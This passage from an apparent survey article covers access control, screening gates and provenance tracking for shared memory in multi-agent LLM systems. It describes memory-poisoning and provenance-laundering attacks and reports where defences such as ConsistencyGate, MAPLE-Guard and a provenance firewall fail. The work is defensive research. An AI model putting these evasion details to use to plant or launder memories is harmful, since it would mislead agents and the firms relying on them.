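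Code that restricts access to memory can also be wrong. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) tested a service that divided each customer's agents into fleets and let an agent read another fleet's entries only if it had a trust level of 2 or more. An agent with a trust level of 1 could still fetch such an entry by giving the entry's ID, because the code for that route checked only that the agent and the entry belonged to the same customer. After the developers fixed the code, the same kind of request failed in all 36 attempts. The missing check had affected every request through that route, but someone could find the error by reading the code and fix it once, which isn't possible with a model's misjudgements.

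The system also has to identify correctly who is making a request. Even a perfect ownership filter fails if the system mistakes somebody at Cedar for one of Alder's staff. In the review screen of *memorywire* (2026), a proposed standard for memory operations, a request to approve or delete an entry must match both the entry's number and the agent that owns it, so a person working with one agent can't alter another's memory by guessing numbers. But everyone who uses the screen shares one access credential, so the system can't tell one human operator from another.

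### How commercial assistants divide memory

*Isolated but Exposed* (2026) describes how three commercial systems separated users as of July 2026. OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude tied each memory to one account, and no other account could read it. Mem0, a memory service that developers can build into their own agents, kept all users' entries in the same databases and filtered them by ownership, with labels for user, agent, session and application. These boundaries don't protect entries from every attack, and the paper presents a way to extract memories despite them.

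ChatGPT's Team and Enterprise workspaces also had a boundary around the whole organisation. Administrators could set how long data was kept, and OpenAI didn't train models on the conversations. The training rule matters for non-interference because training a shared model on one customer's conversations could affect another customer's answers, even if their memories were stored separately.

Salesforce's collective memory and Tencent's Team Memory, by contrast, let agents that serve different people share entries. Colleagues at one company have more reason to accept this than strangers do, because they often work on the same problems and their employer can decide who sees what.

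### Isolation between groups

*Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that existing multi-agent frameworks tend either to share all memory, which leaks private information, or to give each agent its own store, which prevents any transfer of knowledge. The survey suggests role-based access rules as a middle course and calls this kind of solution unexplored, but a detailed proposal had appeared the year before.

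In that proposal, Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Collaborative Memory*, give each user a private tier of memory and add a shared tier with access rules. Each entry carries a permanent record of who contributed it, when, which agents helped to create it, and which resources they used, such as databases or tools. When agent a serves user u at time t, it may read an entry m only if

agents(m) ⊆ agents(u, t) and resources(m) ⊆ resources(a, t)

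An agent can retrieve an entry for a user only if the user currently has permission to use every agent that helped create it, and the retrieving agent currently has permission to use every resource that went into it. If Alder's payroll agent stores a note about overtime, a warehouse worker who isn't allowed to use that agent can't get the note through the support agent either. If Alder withdraws the support agent's access to supplier contracts, that agent immediately loses access to every entry that drew on them, and nobody has to search the memory for those entries.

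But the rule separates people only where their permissions differ. Alder, Birch and Cedar all use the same support agent with the same tools, so the rule would give all three access to every entry in the shared tier, including a false address. Only the private tier keeps the firms apart, and a write policy determines what goes into each tier. Rezazadeh and colleagues leave the design of that policy open. It could be a simple rule, or anonymise names and remove sensitive details before sharing an entry. If a model sorts the entries, the separation that the code enforces depends on the model's judgement.

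*AIM* (2026) has a similar limit. Its system enforces access in the retrieval index, so other users can't retrieve an entry that it has classified as private, but this doesn't help if the classification is wrong. Complete isolation needs no classification, because every entry is private.

Complete isolation can be stricter than privacy requires, though. In an example from *Audience-Bound Persistent Memory* (2026), someone shares a fact in a group conversation that includes Bob. Bob is entitled to hear that fact again when he later talks to the agent alone, but a system that files memories by individual user may not give it to him. The paper proposes labelling each entry with its audience, which the system reads from the messaging channel when it writes the entry. The label stays attached through every summary and rewrite, and the agent can use the entry only if everyone in the current conversation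 belongs to an audience authorised to see it. Because the audience comes from the channel, much as a user's identity comes from a login, no model has to judge who should know what.

### What isolation costs

Isolating each user's memory loses the gains from pooling, so every firm with Alder's export fault has to make the same discovery itself. In MIXUA's test on new tasks, a store that everyone could read raised the pass rate more than twice as much as private memory did.

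Isolation probably does the most harm when problems are rare. If each firm meets a particular fault once every five years on average, a thousand firms would together see about 200 cases a year. That might be enough to compare versions of the program and find where a remedy fails. A single firm has less than a 2% chance of seeing the fault twice in a given year, if the cases occur independently.

A supporter of isolation can reply that the software company can still learn from its customers. Its staff can investigate the fault and publish the fix in the manual, which every agent can read. Information from one firm's memory then reaches another's only through a person. This approach works well for common faults that customers report, but less well when each firm sees only one case and nobody realises that the cases are related.

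### Unequal trust within one user's memory

The main objection to isolation is that it assumes everything in a user's memory deserves the same trust. Birch's memory contains instructions from its own staff, the agent's guesses and text from a stranger's web page. Isolating Birch from other users doesn't separate these from one another, or protect Birch from the false address already in its memory.

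The checker in Trinity wouldn't keep it out either. In Bhattarai and Vu's example, labels run from untrusted through internal to confidential, and information may move up but not down. This rule stops an agent from copying a confidential plan into a public document, but lets it copy an untrusted web page into Birch's confidential memory. Bhattarai and Vu acknowledge that their guarantee covers forbidden actions and not harm from permitted ones, and Birch's agent is permitted to return faulty parts.

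Supporters of isolation answer that developers can divide memory by task and source as well as by user. *Mitigating Unintended Memory Use in LLMs via Structured Memory* tested a division by subject, reorganising one user's memories into fixed domains without changing the memories or the model. This reduced leakage between domains in six of the seven frontier models tested, and domains that the system chose dynamically reduced it in all seven. Such a division could keep a medical detail out of a work email. It wouldn't help Birch, because an agent handling a return would look in the part of memory about returns and find the false address there.

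Birch needs memory divided by source. *ClawMMU* (2026) divides it by source, owner and task. The name comes from the memory management unit, the hardware that stops one program from reading another's memory. *ClawMMU* builds each context for one owner and one scope, and combines two contexts only if the owner explicitly agrees. It also labels new content by source. Later checks stop untrusted text from becoming a policy after being summarized, and stop the agent from using an entry after someone revokes its source.

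*Trojan Hippo Bench* (2026) proves a security guarantee for one kind of source label. Its simulated email assistant gives each memory entry a permanent label when writing it. Once a session retrieves an entry tainted by outside content, a policy blocks tools that could send information out, so no series of emails from an attacker can trigger a call to those tools in that session. This is non-interference between an attacker's emails and those tool calls, within one user's memory.

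Dividing memory further also has the same drawback as isolation, on a smaller scale. Birch's purchasing agent might have to look up a supplier whose details are already in its support agent's memory. A strict division by source would be worse, because much of what a support agent usefully learns comes from web pages and other firms' emails. If Birch wants its agent to keep reading such material, the agent will sometimes have a doubtful address in its context, and the label can prevent harm only if it limits what the agent may do with that address.

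## The case for screening entries before they are shared

Supporters of screening think that pooling and isolation both set an entry's audience too early. Pooling shares the false returns address before anyone has checked it, and isolation withholds Alder's fix even after it has worked a hundred times. Screening starts each entry with a narrow audience and widens it once enough evidence supports the entry.

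*Memory as Middleware for Self-Improving AI Agents* (2026) proposes that the system compare each new entry with what the store already holds before saving it. The system can then add the entry, merge it with an existing one, replace an older one, quarantine it or reject it. Entries are private by default, and sharing them requires a deliberate decision and an admission check. Ding and colleagues found that most current systems instead use a fixed routine to extract and store information, without separately deciding whether a record deserves to be kept.

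### From candidate to shared entry

A candidate entry first goes through the write gate, which can reject it, perhaps because it contains a password, or have a model rewrite it. *UpliftMem* (2026) describes a system that tests each new memory by repeating the task it came from, with only that memory available. If the agent does no better than it did without memory, a model revises the entry and the system repeats the test, up to a fixed number of attempts. This is a weak test because it shows only that the memory helps with its original task. Alder's fix would pass even if it erased the exchange rates in Cedar's older version of the program.

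If the evidence is unclear, the system can hold the candidate in quarantine. *EVISKILL* (2026) is less strict when revising skills. If a set of edits fails validation, it replays each edit against the evidence behind it, provisionally keeps those that pass, and carries unresolved evidence into the next round. A system can also request more evidence. GovMem, described in *When Not to Write Memory* (Qi, Xu and Li, 2026), does this by sending doubtful candidates to a human reviewer.

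Promoting an entry to shared memory usually requires a stronger test. *Designer-RSI* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a graphic-design agent from Adobe that builds a shared library of skills from its users' requests. The system drafts a new skill only after the same gap has appeared three times. The agent then carries out a sample of design requests with and without the skill, starting from the same document and stock images, and a model compares the results. The skill enters the library only if it wins on at least one request and loses on none. Revisions must pass the same test against the existing version. Over five rounds, the system accepted 69 new skills and rejected 67, and accepted 131 revisions and rejected 100. It keeps the evidence behind a rejected new skill so that it can try again in a later round.

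Such comparisons are noisy. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) reran tasks that an agent had solved on every attempt. With its memory unchanged, the agent failed at least once on 25.9% of them. A gate that compares two total scores could therefore promote a useless edit after a lucky run. *SAGE* (2026) proposes comparing the old and new skills question by question and abstaining if chance could explain the difference. *SkillTFM* (2026) adds a separate set of tasks for measuring harm, and stores rejected edits with the reasons for rejection to constrain later proposals.

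Honest contributors may not need such a gate. In one test from the study that reran identical memories, every candidate that passed a basic repair check was accepted, and the memory stayed safe for as long as the test lasted.

Replay works best for procedures with a visible result. The software company could try Alder's fix on test copies of several versions and discover that it destroys data on the older ones. Replay wouldn't expose the fraudster's returns address, because a simulated shipment there would look like any other.

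The last check comes at retrieval, just before the model reads an entry. It can take into account which entries will appear together, but it can also withhold good ones repeatedly. *The Price of Safety* (Bhowmik, 2026) measured this on conversations without attacks. A retrieval filter dropped 2.2% of the memories it judged, and 14.9% of questions lost at least one. In a blind audit of 50 of these decisions, the memory's content did not justify 48. The filter received each memory as a short fragment, without the question or its source message. A write-time check using the same model received whole messages and blocked only 0.4% of them.

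Bhowmik cautions that the two checks also used different prompts, so timing may not explain the whole gap. Neither check measurably reduced the accuracy of the agent's answers, although the experiment could have missed a loss of one or two percentage points. Running four defences together used 4.5% more tokens (the units of text a model processes). Screening therefore seems to have fairly small drawbacks when traffic is harmless.

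### Checking a note against its source

ConsistencyGate (Zhang and Li, 2026) is a write gate meant to catch mistakes that an agent makes while taking notes. In the paper's example, Alice graduated in 2012 according to the source, but the agent's note has 2015. A filter that looks for new or useful information would accept the note, since the wrong year is as new and relevant as the right one.

The gate instead asks a model how strongly the source supports the candidate, on a scale from 0 (unsupported or contradicted) to 1 (fully supported). It asks K times and averages the scores:

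p̂(m | c) = (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_K) / K

Here m is the candidate, c is the source text and each s is one score. The gate stores m if the average score reaches a threshold, τ. Zhang and Li recommend using five scores and setting τ to 0.7. The method assumes that a model supports statements found in the source more consistently than statements it made up.

The paper tested this on real conversations by taking facts from two existing collections, LoCoMo and MSC, and making a false copy of each fact with one detail changed, such as the country somebody had moved from. Half of the candidates were therefore false. With the model Qwen2.5-32B, the gate reduced the false share of stored facts from 50% to 34.1% on LoCoMo and to 36.7% on MSC. The paper reports these as reductions of 31.8% and 26.6%, relative to the starting level.

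The gate also rejected many true facts. It accepted 93% of true facts on MSC, where speakers state facts about themselves plainly, but only 58% on LoCoMo, where the evidence is often implicit or spread across many messages. In one case it gave a score of 0 to the correct statement that a man had gone to a car show with his father, because the supporting memory was a longer sentence about something else. A support agent would often meet this problem. For example, Birch might never announce that it has moved warehouse, but its agent could infer this from several delivery requests.

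Combined with the contamination figures, these acceptance rates mean that about 30% of planted errors got through on LoCoMo and 54% on MSC. The samples were small, with 50 and 41 pairs of facts. The correct facts had also been put in memory beforehand, so the gate could compare each false copy with the right answer, which a live agent often won't have.

The gate's performance depends a good deal on the model. With Llama-3.3-70B, contamination on LoCoMo fell to 19.0% and the gate kept 68% of the true facts. On short synthetic passages, Qwen cut contamination to 1.2% without losing any true facts, so the method seems better suited to notes from documents than from long conversations. Each check took about a third of a second.

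A better model wouldn't help with the false returns address, because the fraudster's page states the address explicitly and an accurate note of it deserves a score of 1. ConsistencyGate tests whether the agent copied its source correctly, and Zhang and Li warn that users could mistake this for a check that the source is true.

### Rules for quarantine and promotion

*MAPLE-Guard* (Xiong, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) screens memory entries at every stage, from when they are written to when another agent uses them. It is for groups of agents that have private memories but can also share entries. It uses fixed rules, not a language model, to combine eight warning signs into a risk score between 0 and 1. The entry's source and its history of passing between agents make up 44% of the score. Most of the rest depends on wording, such as whether the entry contains instructions or statements that it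 is reliable.

The write gate applies its rules in order, and the first match decides:

1. Reject the entry if it appears to contain a password or other credential.
2. Quarantine it if its risk is at least 0.50 and its source or history is suspicious. Some other combinations also lead here, such as a high hazard rating with low trust.
3. Rewrite it if it reads like an instruction, or if its risk is at least 0.38 and it vouches for itself or pushes a particular answer.
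4. Otherwise, store it.

Because of this order, an instruction from a very suspicious source is quarantined before the rewriting rule can apply. A quarantined entry stays in the store, where an investigator can examine it, but agents can't retrieve it. Rewriting is much weaker. It adds a notice that the entry is unverified and lowers its trust rating, but the model can still read the original text.

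The retrieval gate withholds entries with a risk of 0.48 or more. The limit for promotion to the shared store is stricter, at 0.34, and the promotion gate also blocks any entry that has an "external" label or a trust rating below 0.62. Xiong and colleagues don't claim that these numbers are the best ones, but there are good reasons for promotion to be stricter. An agent loses its own experience when the write gate blocks an entry, whereas a block at the promotion gate only keeps other agents from getting something they never had. Other agents are also more likely to misuse a shared entry, because they work in different circumstances and didn't see where it came from.

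Under the published weights, a plainly worded returns address from an outside web page would have a risk of about 0.25. Unless its hazard rating were high, the write gate would store it in Birch's memory, and Birch would still lose parcels. The promotion gate would refuse it because of the external label, so Cedar would be safe. But the promotion gate would also refuse the supplier's real address if an agent had found it on the supplier's website.

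In the main experiments, attackers controlled three of eight agents. Xiong and colleagues counted a task as a success if at least about half of the other agents got it right. They also measured retrieval damage, the share of those agents' final answers that were wrong after the agent had retrieved a poisoned memory. On tasks that involved choosing actions in simulated apps, using a Gemma model, screening only at retrieval gave 65.0% success and 21.6% damage, while using all the gates gave 88.4% success and 0.1% damage.

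In a separate test on long conversation histories, removing the promotion gate reduced success from 73.6% to 60.0% and raised damage from 0.9% to 14.5%, a bigger change than removing any other gate caused. This fits the idea that sharing is the most dangerous step. When nobody attacked, the full system lowered success in only three of ten combinations of model and benchmark, by at most 1.5 points.

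Its advantage depended heavily on feedback that Birch's agent would not have, though. After each task, the system used the benchmark's record of success or failure to adjust its trust in the memories that agents had used. In the app tests, removing this feedback cut success from 88.4% to 67.7% and raised damage to 16.3%. That is only slightly better than screening at retrieval alone, which did have the feedback.

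The attackers also generally didn't know about the screen, and they couldn't forge the records of where entries came from. Even so, the screen performed badly in one setting, where attackers targeted the Gemma agents' use of tools. Damage there was 56.1%, compared with 32.3% for PIGuard, a detector of planted instructions that checked only retrieved text.

### How reliable an entry must be

How strict a promotion gate should be depends on what good and bad entries do to their readers. Suppose that a good entry gives each reader a benefit b, a bad one does harm h, and the chance that an entry is good is p. The expected value of sharing it with one reader is

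pb − (1 − p)h

Sharing an entry has positive expected value when p > h/(b + h), where p is the probability that the entry is good, b is the benefit of a good entry, and h is the harm from a bad one. If a good entry saves a firm one hour of work and a bad one wastes 20, p must exceed 20/21, or about 95.2%, so an entry that is probably true can still be too risky to share.

If 20 of 1,000 candidates are bad, a gate that passes 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad promotes 882 good entries and 2 bad ones, so 99.8% of the shared store is good. If each good entry saves an hour and each bad one loses 20, a firm that uses every entry once saves 882 hours and loses 40, for a net gain of 842. Sharing all 1,000 candidates without a gate would still be worthwhile, because 98% are good, but the net gain would be only 580 hours.

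Now suppose an attacker studies the gate, and 60% of the 100 bad candidates among the 1,000 get through. The gate promotes 810 good entries and 60 bad ones, so 93.1% of the store is good, which is below the threshold. Each firm saves 810 hours from the good entries and loses 1,200 from the bad ones.

The attacker's skill causes more of the harm here than the number of bad candidates does. If the gate had still stopped 90% of the 100 bad candidates, each firm would have had a net gain of 610 hours. Sharing becomes harmful once 41 get through. "False promotion rate" could mean either the share of promoted entries that are bad (6.9%) or the share of bad candidates that the gate promotes (60%). The first determines whether readers benefit, and the second measures how well the gate resists this attacker.

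A gate's pass rates also determine how good the candidates must be before screening. Screening multiplies the odds that an entry is good by the share of good entries the gate passes divided by the share of bad entries it passes. The table applies this to the invented gate and to ConsistencyGate with Qwen2.5-32B, again assuming a bad entry does 20 times as much harm as a good one does good.

| Gate | Good entries passed | Bad entries passed | Share of candidates that must already be good |
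|---|---|---|---|
| No gate | 100% | 100% | 95% |
| Invented gate | 90% | 10% | 69% |
| Invented gate, facing the attacker | 90% | 60% | 93% |
| ConsistencyGate on LoCoMo | 58% | 30% | 91% |
| ConsistencyGate on MSC | 93% | 54% | 92% |

If those test results held in live use, ConsistencyGate alone would turn sharing from harmful to worthwhile only when about 91% to 95% of candidates were already good. With Llama-3.3-70B on LoCoMo, the lower limit would be 82%, which would make the gate considerably more useful.

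The assumption of fixed harm may be too pessimistic, because a bad entry does damage only if the model relies on it. *Selective Memory for Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a small test with 50 items, 80% of them distractors. A gate that kept all ten correct facts and let in two to four distractors raised accuracy from 13.3% to 100%. Correct facts then outnumbered the wrong ones, and the model could pick them out. Birch's store contains no correct returns address alongside the false one, so that one error could do its full damage.

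The attacker's 60% pass rate is invented, but separate tests suggest it is plausible. In *MemPoison*, Gao, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a range of defences on ten models with 1,227 cases. One write-time check compared each candidate entry with trusted memories and rejected any that seemed to contradict or redirect them. It reduced the share of responses that matched the attacker's aim from 62.6% to 20.1%.

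The check did best against a single, openly harmful entry, where the attacker's success rate fell to 4.8%. The rate was 22.5% when the attack was spread over several entries that looked harmless separately, and 27.8% when an entry had no effect until a particular situation arose. A write gate is bound to have trouble stopping these attacks, because it screens an entry before it's clear what the agent will read with it or use it for. These percentages measure the agents' behaviour, so they can't replace the pass rates in the table. In *SMSR* (2026), attacks written to evade a content filter succeeded in every trial.

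A gate that is too strict defeats the purpose of having memory. When Gao and colleagues tested a control that rejected every update, attackers succeeded in only 3.7% of cases, but the agents answered just 2.2% of questions that depended on legitimate new information.

### Why audience size still matters

It seems natural to demand more evidence for an entry that a thousand firms will read than for one that three will read. But if N firms read it and the entry is equally likely to help each of them, the expected value is

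N[pb − (1 − p)h]

A larger N increases the benefit of a good decision and the harm of a bad one, but it doesn't change which decisions are good. The threshold is therefore 95.2% whether there are three firms or 3,000.

The size of the audience also matters indirectly. A false address in the shared store could send every firm's parcels to a fraudster, so attackers have more to gain when more firms share the store. They will submit more bad candidates and study the gate more carefully. Both lower p, so a gate that was good enough for three firms may be inadequate for 3,000, even though the threshold hasn't changed.

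Sharing also makes failures happen together. If 1,000 firms each had an independent 1% chance of storing a false address, about ten would lose parcels. If they all relied on one shared address with a 1% chance of being false, the expected number of victims would still be ten, but the actual number would be either zero or 1,000. The software company would have only one entry to delete, but even if it could help ten customers recover their parcels, it might be unable to help 1,000 at once, which would increase the harm to each customer.

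A large audience also justifies the time that better checks take. In the example without an attacker, screening added 262 hours of value for each firm, or 0.262 hours per candidate. A check that takes five hours per candidate would be worth the time once 20 firms used the store. Du and colleagues needed this kind of scale because their test runs each request several times, with and without the proposed change, and a single design session can last 15 minutes.

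Simple checks can settle the easy cases, leaving only the difficult ones for more thorough checks. *Dual-Layer Agentic Memory with Fast Write Routing and Slow Consolidation* (2026) uses a small model to settle easy decisions about what to store and passes uncertain ones to a larger model. A person could be added as the final check. It would be absurd for someone to ring the supplier about every address that Birch's agent notes down, but one call before 1,000 firms start using an address would add almost no work per firm.

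## The case for tracking where entries came from and limiting what they can do

Some bad entries will get through even the strictest gate. Supporters of tracking therefore want an entry's recorded origin to limit which actions the agent can take based on it. Birch's agent could still mention the fraudster's returns address, but it couldn't send a parcel there until Birch's staff had confirmed the address.

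This is easier than screening because the system needs to know only that the address came from a web page, not whether it is true. The software that fetched the page can record the source. The approach still fails if the agent loses that record when it rewrites its notes, or if so many entries get low ratings that the agent can do very little without asking.

### How a summary launders its source

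*Memory Provenance Laundering in LLM Agents* (Xu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) studies how the record of an entry's source disappears. Provenance laundering happens when consolidation makes something the agent read elsewhere look like the user's own history or instructions. In the paper's example, a web page recommends a workflow for setting up monitors, and the agent's note describes it as the user's workflow. The false returns address could likewise become the note "Birch returns faulty parts to this address".

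Xu and colleagues split each test into two tasks. In the first, a model condensed what an agent had read, including an attacker's text, into a memory. In the second, an agent retrieved that memory while doing something else. An attack succeeded if the memory alone led the agent to take a high-risk action, such as a payment, that the user had neither requested nor confirmed. The laundering rate was the share of memories that presented outside content as user history, an established workflow or a confirmation.

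Six memory-writing models had laundering rates of 95.8% to 100% on 96 attacks involving banking, messaging, travel and office tools. Their attack success rates were much lower, from 5.2% to 49.0%, so an agent could seem fairly safe even when nearly all of its planted memories had gained false authority. The prompt asked the models for helpful memories and didn't mention sources, so the rates reflect ordinary note-taking rather than the best these models could do.

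Filters that read the finished memory did badly. On 30 synthetic attacks with memories written by Qwen2.5-14B, a detector of injected instructions left the success rate unchanged at 93.3%. *Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* (2026) attributes this to signs of trust being malleable, meaning that rewording can change them, and agents reword everything they store. The paper argues that authority to act should depend on an origin that rewording cannot alter, and that a trusted tool's output should get a low rating if it only repeats untrusted text.

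Text can still influence an agent after being summarised, even when it contains no instructions. *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents* simulated two versions of each online discussion, one in which the first agent to reply was hostile and one in which it was constructive. The later agents had neutral instructions and saw a running summary along with the message they were answering. A classifier scored the toxicity of all text from 0 to 1, with 0.5 as the limit for safe text.

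Every summary in the 200 pairs passed. Summaries of the hostile discussions scored 0.085 on average, but the replies that followed them averaged 0.141, compared with 0.001 in the constructive versions. Part of that 0.140 gap came from the messages the agents were answering. When the agents saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097. These figures are for GPT-4o mini. With Llama-3.1-8B, the original gap was only about 0.015, so the size of the effect depends heavily on the model.

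Redacting or rewriting hostile messages before the model summarised them reduced the gap from 0.140 to less than 0.001, whereas rewriting the finished summaries reduced it only to 0.086. Similarly, Xu and colleagues found that filtering finished memories for signs of an outside source left the attack success rate with Qwen2.5-3B at 86.7%, because the summaries no longer contained those signs. A system therefore has to record where text came from when it arrives, and keep that record where the summarising model can't change it.

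### A firewall between memory and action

Xu and colleagues' defence, the Provenance-Preserving Memory Firewall, stores each memory as a record with six fields:

m = (c, s, τ, h, r, e)

Here c is the text, s its source, τ its trust level, h the history of its transformations and r its risk labels, while e marks whether the text derives from outside material. The summarising model writes c, and the platform writes the rest. If a web page causes the model to add "the user has confirmed this" to the text, the trust level doesn't change.

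The trust levels, from lowest to highest, are unknown, external, trusted tool, user history, user-confirmed and system. Consolidation may not raise a source's authority. For each claim q in a memory,

auth(q, m) ≤ min {auth(o) : o ∈ supp(q)}

where supp(q) is the set of observations that support the claim. A claim is a detail that could become part of an action, such as an address or an account number. If one note combines Birch's warehouse hours, which its staff supplied, with the false returns address, the hours keep the staff's authority and the address stays external. Only a recorded event, such as a user's confirmation, can raise a claim's level, and it counts only for the same user, target and kind of risk.

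Before the agent uses a tool, the firewall works out which memories support the action. It uses the memory identifiers that the agent cites or, if the agent cites none, looks for memories containing the same address, account or file. If several match, it uses the lowest trust level among them. It then compares that level with the minimum for the action.

| Kind of action | Minimum trust | What Birch's agent could do |
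|---|---|---|
| Reading or searching | External | Tell staff which address the web page gives |
| Opening a saved workflow or account | User history | Open a returns portal that Birch has used before |
| Causing an outside effect, paying, or changing a password | User-confirmed | Ship parts once staff have approved the address |

The firewall blocked every unauthorised high-risk action in every test where its labels were intact. The largest set drawn from recorded agent runs had 629 attacks. In another test, an attack counted as successful only if it changed data on a working web server. All 20 attacks succeeded without a defence and none succeeded with the firewall, which also allowed all five legitimate actions.

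The design needs both recorded origins and a check before actions. With Qwen2.5-3B, the synthetic attacks still succeeded 96.7% of the time when the source was written into the memory's text but there was no check before actions. A check without recorded origins stopped every attack but also refused every legitimate action. The full firewall stopped the attacks without refusing any legitimate actions.

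These perfect scores are less impressive than they look because the test cases came with the labels that the firewall reads. Legitimate actions had a record of the user's confirmation, and attacks had none. The results show that rewording can't get around the rule, but they don't show how often a live system would have the right records. When Xu and colleagues deleted 20% of the provenance records, attacks still failed, but only 81.4% of legitimate actions went through. The guarantee also depends on the labels being genuine, and 8.8% of attacks succeeded when 10% of confirmations were forged.

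The firewall interfered little with ordinary use. In 200 test cases that involved recalling facts, continuing a workflow, reusing preferences or taking confirmed actions, it never asked for confirmation unnecessarily. In 50 more cases where a confirmation was missing, one request was enough. Xu and colleagues did not study whether people who see many requests start approving them without looking. They also didn't test memory shared between customers. Since each confirmation belongs to one user, a mistaken approval at Birch shouldn't authorise a shipment for Cedar.

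The firewall has a large gap, though. Birch's staff could ask the agent for the returns address, read it in the reply and post the parcel themselves. The hostile summaries would also have got past it, because a rude reply doesn't require a confirmed address or account. *ClawMMU* has the same limit. Its design checks the values in a tool call, but not the model's decision to make the call, which anything in the context window may influence.

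*PerMIT* (Jiang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) deals with influence by keeping untrusted memory away from the main agent. A second model, which has no tools, searches that memory, and the main agent receives only a placeholder for each result until a verifier, either a person or a language model, confirms the exact text. Jiang and colleagues proved that hidden memory can affect the agent only through what the system displays for confirmation, and the proof for the single-user case was checked by computer. No attack succeeded in their tests with model verifiers, but a model verifier has to make the kind of judgement that origin tracking was supposed to avoid.

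### How distrust spreads

A rule that no entry may outrank its sources works well while each note has one source, but it causes problems when the system merges notes and gives the whole merged entry the lowest label among them. Suppose Birch's agent combines the false returns address with the supplier's opening hours, and the whole note is labelled external. If the agent later merges that note with the supplier's bank details, which Birch's accountant had confirmed, the bank details become external too, and the agent can no longer pay an invoice without asking.

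The spread can be fast. Suppose 99% of the entries in a large store are trusted, and in each round of consolidation the agent rewrites every entry using k entries drawn at random. A new entry is trusted only if all k of its parents were, so after n rounds the trusted share is

0.99^(kⁿ)

| Rounds of consolidation | Trusted share, two parents each | Trusted share, five parents each |
|---|---|---|
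| 0 | 99% | 99% |
| 1 | 98.0% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 96.1% | 77.8% |
| 3 | 92.3% | 28.5% |
| 4 | 85.1% | 0.2% |
| 8 | 7.6% | practically none |

Real agents usually merge related entries, which would keep the damage within one subject for longer, and new trusted entries keep arriving. But the rule never raises a rating, so the restrictions accumulate unless there is a way to restore trust. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) calls this label creep.

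Some versions of the rule are stricter. *AgentKernel* (2026) discusses giving everything from a session the session's lowest rating. If Alder's agent read one web page while repairing the invoice export, the fix would count as web content. *ClawMMU*, whose rule comes from a 1977 policy for computer systems, treats the model as an untrusted source because planted text can steer what it writes. Every note the model writes starts at the lowest level, even if all its sources were trusted, and stays there until the owner approves it.

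### Keeping the labels useful

One remedy is to label smaller pieces. Xu and colleagues' rule applies to each claim, so the bank details could keep their rating inside a mixed note. *AgentKernel* labels each item according to the parts of the session that support it. This works only if the system identifies those parts correctly, and an attacker can write text that blurs the boundaries between them. Labeling the whole session avoids this risk. *AgentKernel* accepts it and uses separate limits on the agent's tools as a backup.

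Another option is to pass on distrust only from sources that influenced the response. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) describes a method by Siddiqui and colleagues that finds which messages influenced a response, then generates the response again from those messages alone. The omitted messages can't have affected the new response, so their ratings don't matter. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) reports that this selective labelling matched the stricter method in at least 85% of cases and restricted considerably less material.

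Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, apply the same idea to stored memories. Their system keeps a graph of which entries contributed to which others, and gives each link a weight w between 0 and 1 for how strongly the parent influenced the child. With 0 for trusted and 3 for external, the rating of an entry is

rating(child) = max {rating(parent) : w(parent, child) > θ}

Parents with weights at or below the threshold θ don't count. A secondary language model can supply the weights, and its errors matter more as chains get longer. Suppose the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the weight before it. The fifth link then has a weight of about 0.22, which is below a threshold of 0.3. The fifth rewrite therefore has no parent that counts, so the system labels it trusted by default, even though it derives from the attacker's text.

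Ouyang and Hou simulated this pattern and concluded that chains of five links need a threshold of 0.1 or less. They note that operators can instead make "untrusted" the default, but this causes more false alarms. Either choice brings back some of the over-labelling that the weights were meant to reduce.

Their system can also repair an action instead of refusing it. If the agent proposes a recipient from an untrusted note, the system looks for an authorised value for the same field and substitutes it. For example, a supplier contract in Birch's memory might contain the real returns address, and the parcel could then go there without anyone's approval. If the memory holds no authorised address, the system refuses the shipment.

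Finally, somebody can check the doubtful value and raise its rating. In PerMIT, the verifier sees the exact value, its source and the user's original instruction. A confirmation covers that value for that tool, but isn't limited to one task or date. If someone at Birch carelessly approved the false address, the agent could reuse it for every later return. *ClawMMU* is stricter. An owner can grant a standing permission, such as to pay the rent each month, but it applies only when no untrusted content has entered the context that led to the action. Otherwise the owner has to approve the specific call.

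PerMIT also counts confirmations across users. Once enough users have endorsed the same entry for the same tool, the entry is promoted, and other users' agents can use it without a new check. A rejection can halt promotion and pass the decision to a panel of later users. In tests with communities of up to 90 agents, no directly planted entry was promoted, and the shared knowledge helped new agents with unfamiliar telephone-support tasks. Jiang and colleagues also proved that the risk of promoting a poisoned entry falls as the community grows, under assumptions that include a cap on how many identities the attacker controls.

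This would let Alder's fix reach Cedar with some authority behind it. But a confirmation in PerMIT shows that an entry is permitted, not that it is true. A hundred firms could approve an address without calling the supplier, and they would still not know where it leads.

### GitHub Copilot's memory

*Building an agentic memory system for GitHub Copilot* describes how GitHub's coding assistant records the origins of what it remembers. When an agent learns something useful about a project's code, it can save the fact with citations to the lines that support it. In GitHub's example, an agent reviewing a change notices the same version number in three files. It stores a note that the numbers must match, citing a line in each file.

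When a later session starts, Copilot puts the repository's most recent memories into the prompt and instructs the agent to check a memory's citations before using it. If the code contradicts the memory, Copilot encourages the agent to store a corrected version. GitHub chose this over a separate service that would tidy the whole store because checking a few lines when a memory is needed takes less work. The check is weaker than Xu and colleagues' firewall in one respect, since a model carries it out and could make mistakes or be fooled.

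Memories about a repository stay within it. An agent can create one only when working for someone with write access to the code, and use one only for someone with read access. GitHub's documentation describes a second kind of memory, personal preferences, which follow one user across repositories. Copilot can't check a preference against code, so it uses its judgement. Since GitHub's May 2026 update, the prompt asking permission to save a memory has shown whether it will be visible only to the user or to everyone on the repository. Repository owners can review and delete shared facts.

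Memories can also expire. In January 2026, GitHub announced that every Copilot memory would expire after 28 days. Under the current rules, Copilot deletes a memory that has gone unused for 28 days, and the count may restart when an agent successfully checks and uses it. This removes facts that nobody needs, but a false memory could survive indefinitely if it kept passing the check. A fixed expiry date would remove it, but would also remove good memories that are rarely needed. If Alder's export failed once a year, the agent would have to work out the fix again each time.

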